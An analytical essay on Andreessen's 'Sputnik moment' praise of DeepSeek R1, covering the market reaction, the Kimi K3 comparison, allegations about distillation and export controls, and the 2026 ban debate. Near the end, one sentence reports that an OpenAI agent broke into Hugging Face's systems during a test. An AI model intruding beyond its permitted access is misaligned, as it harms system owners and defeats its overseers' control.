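Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, and the shock of its launch led the United States to reorganise its space programme and eventually to land people on the Moon. Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" but did not say which part of this history he meant.

The Sputnik comparison describes R1 itself poorly. Sputnik came from a secret state programme and did something no one had done before, whereas R1 came from a private company that published its method, and it only roughly matched OpenAI's o1.

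Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of the discussion site Reddit, made this objection on X and proposed "Google moment" instead. The Soviets had shown that a satellite was possible but had not shared the blueprints. Wong thought a better parallel was 2004, when Google's filings to go public revealed that it had built an enormous computing system by linking cheap, ordinary machines with clever software, while its competitors were buying the most expensive hardware. On this view, R1 was an engineering lesson that anyone could copy. The comparison fits DeepSeek's method better than its later fortunes. Google went on to dominate its market. Siegler (2026) noted in *DeepSought* that DeepSeek's app had dropped out of the top 500 in Apple's US store within a year.

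Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, was harsher and said the analogy revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek. In Malik's view, R1 was no technical advance on existing models but changed the economics. Malik also argued that if a group at an American university had built it, people would have celebrated without a global panic. Wong said much the same about an imaginary laboratory in the Midwest. This argument seems right about the politics but doubtful about the share prices, because an investor who feared that AI would need fewer chips had the same reason to sell Nvidia wherever the discovery came from.

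Fareed Zakaria's *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* defended the comparison and went further than Andreessen, calling the episode "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik". Few people in 1957 believed that the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than the American one, whereas DeepSeek was a private company succeeding cheaply in what Zakaria considered the most important technology of the future. Zakaria therefore found the news more worrying because R1 was not a state project, a fact that others count against the analogy. His argument depends heavily on DeepSeek's low costs, though he admitted that the true cost was unclear.

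Siegler offered perhaps the best defence of the Sputnik comparison by taking the history literally. In 1957 the United States was already close to reaching space, and Sputnik made it hurry. American companies were also building reasoning models when R1 appeared. Soon afterwards, according to Sherwood News, Elon Musk's xAI said it would add similar reasoning to Grok 3, and OpenAI later released an open-weights model of its own.

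Much of the national effort that a Sputnik moment is supposed to set off came before Andreessen's post. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle had announced Stargate, a data centre project starting at $100 billion, in the week before the sell-off, and Meta had announced its $65 billion two days before the post. On the evening of 27 January, Trump told Republican members of Congress that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industries, a more modest phrase than Andreessen's and probably a more accurate one. He also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI.

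### The recovery, and a second Chinese model

Nvidia's shares regained part of their loss the next day, and the Nasdaq 100 recovered all of its loss within days, Sherwood News reported. *Markets caught in cross-currents*, a March 2025 review by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, mentioned the episode only as a brief bout of nerves. By January 2026 Nvidia's shares were up 58% since the sell-off, according to Insurance Journal. That gain is measured from Monday's low close, and the shares were about 31% above their price on the Friday before. By then Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend roughly $475 billion between them in 2026. In November 2026 the news agency Xinhua reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier.

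Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the response to DeepSeek a "massive overreaction". Some analysts had thought so at the time. Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein said DeepSeek's models were "fantastic, but they aren't miracles either", according to Lincoln Daily News' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025* (2025).

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 makes a useful comparison, since this was another open Chinese model close to the American frontier. Taboga set the two market reactions side by side:

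| Change in price | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI laboratory) | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI laboratory) | not yet listed | −35.1% |

The Nasdaq 100 fell by almost the same amount both times, but in July chip stocks fell much less and Moonshot's Chinese competitors fell the most. Taboga attributes the difference to price. R1 had cost more than 90% less to use than OpenAI's comparable model, whereas a standard set of tests cost only 29% less to run on Kimi K3 than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Investors had little reason to expect the world to need fewer chips, but good reason to think Zhipu and MiniMax had a strong new competitor.

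The comparison is rough, because chip shares were already falling in July and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Still, it suggests that the fear behind Nvidia's record loss was mainly about cost, since a Chinese model near the frontier hurt Nvidia's shares far less when it wasn't especially cheap. Kimi K3 also needed a lot of hardware. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Ji and Pedone in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that running it well took Nvidia systems costing $4 million to $6 million per rack. Within days of the release, Moonshot had to temporarily stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

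## Did the praise contradict Andreessen's stance on China?

Andreessen called Chinese leadership in AI the technology's greatest danger nineteen months before he praised R1. When American investors welcomed a Chinese model in January 2025, some of their peers accused them of hypocrisy. Whether that charge applies to Andreessen depends on what he had feared about China.

### His record before R1

In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen rejected four common fears about AI, including mass unemployment and human extinction, and accepted a fifth, that it would help bad people do bad things. He added that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. The writer Alan Jacobs posted an annotated copy of the essay, complaining that Andreessen wanted to thwart China in a way that would also enrich people like himself.

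Andreessen argued that the Chinese Communist Party saw AI as a tool for controlling its population and meant to spread it abroad through 5G networks, development loans and consumer apps such as TikTok, which he described as front ends to China's "centralized command and control AI". He answered with Ronald Reagan's line on the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose", and wanted Western AI to dominate everywhere, "including ultimately inside China itself".

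In the same essay, Andreessen called for "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". He wrote that open models would help students all over the world and make AI available to everyone who could benefit from it. So he already held both of the positions that people later found hard to reconcile. In 2023 there was little conflict between them, because the best-known open models were Western ones such as Meta's Llama.

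A month later, Andreessen said on Joe Rogan's podcast that officials in Washington were hostile to technology companies until someone mentioned China, at which point the "exact same person" wanted those companies to succeed (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). He plainly believed in what he called a "new cold war", and he had also noticed that it was useful to his industry.

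China is less prominent in *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz's (2024) case for startups. They called American technology supremacy "a first class political issue on par with any other", but the opponents they described at most length were large American companies that persuade governments to write rules smaller competitors cannot meet.

### Who made the charge

Joshua Kushner, founder of the venture capital firm Thrive Capital and brother of Trump's son-in-law Jared, made the best-known version of this criticism. On X, he attacked "'pro america' technologists openly supporting a chinese model". He alleged that DeepSeek had trained the model on leading American models, using chips that "likely violate export controls", and that the company's terms of service let it take American customers' data "back to china". *China's AI Advance* (Stoll, 2025) reproduced the post on 27 January,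 three days after Andreessen's praise.

Kushner named nobody. Andreessen, a Trump adviser who had just called R1 a gift, was an obvious target, but so were many others. Jammot (2025), in *With China's DeepSeek, US tech fears red threat*, reports that Palmer Luckey, a defence entrepreneur who supports Trump, complained about the publicity in general, suggesting that people were amplifying DeepSeek's success to undermine the president's policies.

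Few critics seem to have accused Andreessen of inconsistency by name. Lina Khan, who had just left as head of the Federal Trade Commission, named him in a New York Times essay that February, but she was discussing his Sputnik post, and her complaint was about regulation.

### Kushner's three allegations

OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would break OpenAI's terms of service, but it did not publish that evidence at the time. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the referees of its Nature paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model, like most, had been trained on web text that included some written by AI.

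R1-Zero learned to reason without worked solutions, which supports DeepSeek on the central point. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek had no complete chain of steps to copy. A contribution from American models to V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, is harder to rule out, whether it came through text on the web or more deliberately.

Kushner's claim that DeepSeek's chips were likely illegal went further than the public evidence about R1. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the first American export rules. The US banned sales of the H800 as well in October 2023, but a company that bought them earlier had broken no law. Jammot wrote that DeepSeek had used authorised chips. DeepSeek's reported stockpile of some 50,000 Nvidia chips doesn't prove otherwise, because Kowatek's repost describes them as "Hopper"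 chips, a generation that includes both the H800 and the more powerful H100, which Nvidia could never legally sell to China.

The claim about customer data was true of DeepSeek's own app and website, but not of copies of R1 running elsewhere. Perplexity, an American search company, was already offering R1 and said it kept users' data in the United States.

More accusations have followed, mostly against other companies. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of "illicitly" extracting capabilities from its models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), a Gizmodo article reposted by ChinaTechNews. The Trump administration calls such distillation "adversarial" when companies do it on an industrial scale. In July 2026 a White House official said Moonshot had both distilled American models and used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi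 K3. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. This doesn't settle what DeepSeek did in 2024, but it makes distillation by Chinese laboratories look more common than it did when Kushner posted.

### The "psyop" theory

Neal Khosla's unsupported claim that DeepSeek was a Chinese state operation with faked costs has held up less well than Kushner's allegations. Outsiders could test R1, and even Amodei, a competitor, accepted the cost figure for V3.

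Rampell rejected the theory for a different reason, saying that China is extremely good at mathematics. Its team came first in the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2019 to 2023, so nobody should be surprised when Chinese researchers produce a major advance. This explains how DeepSeek could have built R1 but doesn't answer the accusation about costs, and Rampell admitted that the true spending was hard to confirm.

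### Andreessen's own reply

Andreessen discussed R1 at length soon after the sell-off in *The Battle For Tech Supremacy*, episode 410 of the podcast Invest Like The Best. MD, a writer for the Chinese outlet Bright Company, published an abridged translation. AI tools helped to condense it, so it is more reliable for his arguments than for his wording.

Andreessen addressed most of Kushner's points without naming him. He said it was false that using DeepSeek meant giving information to China, since anyone could run R1 themselves or through Perplexity, Microsoft or Amazon. He put the cost of suitable hardware at $6,000, though an ordinary home computer would not be enough.

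Andreessen found it ironic that OpenAI would complain about distillation. Google had invented the Transformer, the design behind large language models, and published it in 2017. Research on neural networks goes back to 1943, and governments paid for much of it. He thought no company could claim to have built its models from scratch, and DeepSeek had already released R1 in any case.

This reply is only partly convincing. Google published its Transformer paper for others to use, whereas OpenAI's terms forbid customers from training competing models on its outputs. Andreessen's argument about copyright was stronger. American AI companies train on other people's writing and defend this as similar to a person reading a book, so it is awkward for them to object when someone learns from what their models write. He also repeated a theory, which he called unproven, that DeepSeek wrote English so well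 because it had trained on pirated books that American laboratories were afraid to use.

Andreessen said the United States still led in AI and that most of DeepSeek's ideas came from American and European research. He accepted that the national interest might sometimes justify limits on competition, but he doubted that politics would produce sensible ones, because large companies would use the Chinese threat to get protection for themselves. He was ambivalent about export controls, which held China back in some ways but had also pushed DeepSeek to do more with weaker chips and given China a reason to build its own chip industry.

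### Whether the two positions conflict

If what matters is which country's companies and researchers benefit most from AI, a free Chinese model may be welcome. American startups can build on it, American laboratories can copy its methods, and DeepSeek earns nothing from copies run on American servers. Andreessen said Meta was already taking R1 apart to improve Llama. The economist John Cochrane made a similar case in a passage that Stoll quoted, comparing AI to the railways, whose greatest benefit went to Kansas wheat farms rather than the railway companies. On this view, Andreessen could fear Chinese dominance and still be grateful for R1.

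His 2023 essay fits this reading. In it, he warned of central control, with Chinese apps and networks reporting back to Beijing. DeepSeek's app closely matches that description, but the downloaded weights do not, and his praise was for the open release.

Andreessen is harder to defend if the spread of Chinese models is itself a form of dominance. His colleague Rampell came close to saying so in the essay that called DeepSeek a gift. Rampell argued that whoever "controls AI" will control the answers to questions such as what happened on 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and that an adversary could distort a model's answers without users noticing. By April 2026 the firm was stating the point more strongly. a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), which presents the argument of Andreessen's co-founder, describes American policy as having handed cultural dominance to "Beijing's weights",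 which it calls "the encoded values that will shape how billions of devices interpret everything".

If Horowitz is right, a very good free model from China is a problem because so many people want it, and it was odd for Andreessen to call one "a profound gift to the world." Users can retrain R1, which weakens the objection, but many will use it unmodified, with its censorship intact.

An American company that builds on Chinese models also depends on Chinese laboratories to keep releasing new ones.

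The post did not contradict Andreessen's writing on open source or his fear of centrally controlled Chinese AI. It is in tension with his aim of worldwide American dominance, and even more with the argument about values that his firm has since adopted. He could have resolved much of this tension by adding that he wished an American company had released R1 first.

### The money on each side

Kushner had an obvious interest. His firm, Thrive, was one of OpenAI's leading backers (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025, *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning*), and a free model comparable to o1 threatened OpenAI's prices. Thrive did not respond to Schwartz and Garfinkle's request for comment. The venture firm run by Khosla's father, Vinod, had also invested in OpenAI.

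Andreessen's interests were more mixed. a16z had invested in closed developers, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, as well as open AI companies. It also backs many startups that buy access to models and benefit when prices fall. Andreessen acknowledged this on the podcast, saying that a founder must choose one strategy but a venture capitalist can make contradictory bets, which made it easy for him to favour as much competition as possible.

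These interests don't show that anyone was insincere, but they make it unsurprising that an investor with a concentrated stake in OpenAI saw a threat while a firm with stakes on every side saw an opportunity.

### Using R1 to argue against regulation

Andreessen's colleagues quickly used R1 to argue against the Biden administration's AI policy. Martin Casado said it showed that the reasoning behind two years of regulation had been "wrongheaded", and that stopping American companies from releasing open models would only limit the spread of American technology. Rampell wrote that Biden's executive order on AI had sought to bar open source as a threat to national security. That overstates the order, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and commissioned a study of open-weight models, but did not ban them.

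Khan objected to this use of the scare. In her 2025 New York Times essay *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants*, she argued that DeepSeek had exposed a lack of competition among American technology companies. She warned that the largest of them might now ask the government to relax testing requirements for new models, or to ignore their takeovers of smaller competitors.

Khan and Andreessen agree on more than this suggests, since both accuse big companies of using government to shut out newcomers. But Khan wanted firmer enforcement of competition law, while Andreessen mainly wanted the government not to interfere. R1's success doesn't show which of them is right. A small Chinese company caught up with American companies that faced few binding AI rules, so it is hard to blame regulation. Those American companies were also competing hard with one another, which weakens Khan's case for firmer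 enforcement.

### Andreessen's position in 2026

Andreessen was still impressed a year after the post. In January 2026 remarks, published in translation by the investment platform Longport, he compared DeepSeek's release to a supernova and said nobody had expected such a model from a hedge fund. He also mentioned Moonshot's Kimi models and said Chinese progress in open AI had surprised both Washington and Silicon Valley. In February, he described AI as becoming a two-horse race between the United States and China, according to the summary of The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen* (2026). He is now a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*.

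His colleagues have put more emphasis on the need for American alternatives. Horowitz made the case about values in April 2026, and Anjney Midha had already lamented that China was winning at open source. Both have worked at Andreessen's firm, but these statements are their own.

The question became one of policy after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Four days later, Axios reported that the Trump administration might move to ban advanced Chinese models and that some officials had previously tried to bring in de facto bans, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The threat may have been smaller than this report suggested. 观察者网's *白宫被警告：若封禁中国模型，硅谷百家企业瞬间完蛋* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Politico report, cites two unnamed people who said that senior officials discussed the issue that week but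 did not seriously consider a complete ban. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did raise the possibility of sanctions on companies that steal American technology through distillation.

The opposition was broad:

- Nearly 200 startups and other companies, including Y Combinator and Proton, told Trump that a ban would not stop Chinese models from spreading elsewhere and would hurt American developers. One member of their group, Suhail Doshi, said hundreds of companies would be finished at once, to Anthropic's benefit. The group calls itself the Little Tech Association, a phrase familiar from a16z's manifesto, but the shared name is no evidence that a16z was behind it.
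- Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signed an industry letter in defence of open models, which OpenAI also supported, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).
- Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban. He wanted compulsory safety tests for open and closed models alike, along with measures to slow China's AI development.
- Mark Zuckerberg called a ban "not an effective solution", as Constantin (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models*, reported. In January 2025 he had criticised DeepSeek's censorship and said "we should want the American model to win".

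Zuckerberg's two statements, like Andreessen's, combine wanting America to win with leaving Chinese models available. By the summer of 2026, much of the American industry held some version of that view. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, after which a ban could no longer have kept the model from anyone outside the United States.

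*Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary reposted by ChinaTechNews, added the practical point that when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that month, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, as part of its defence.

Andreessen does not seem to have played a prominent public part in the July dispute, and the views of Horowitz, Casado or the startups should not be taken as his. His closest statement on the question is his 2023 line that there should be no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever. Taken literally, it rules out a ban on Kimi K3. But he wrote it in an essay whose last proposal was to make sure that China lost, and before any Chinese open model had come close to the American frontier.
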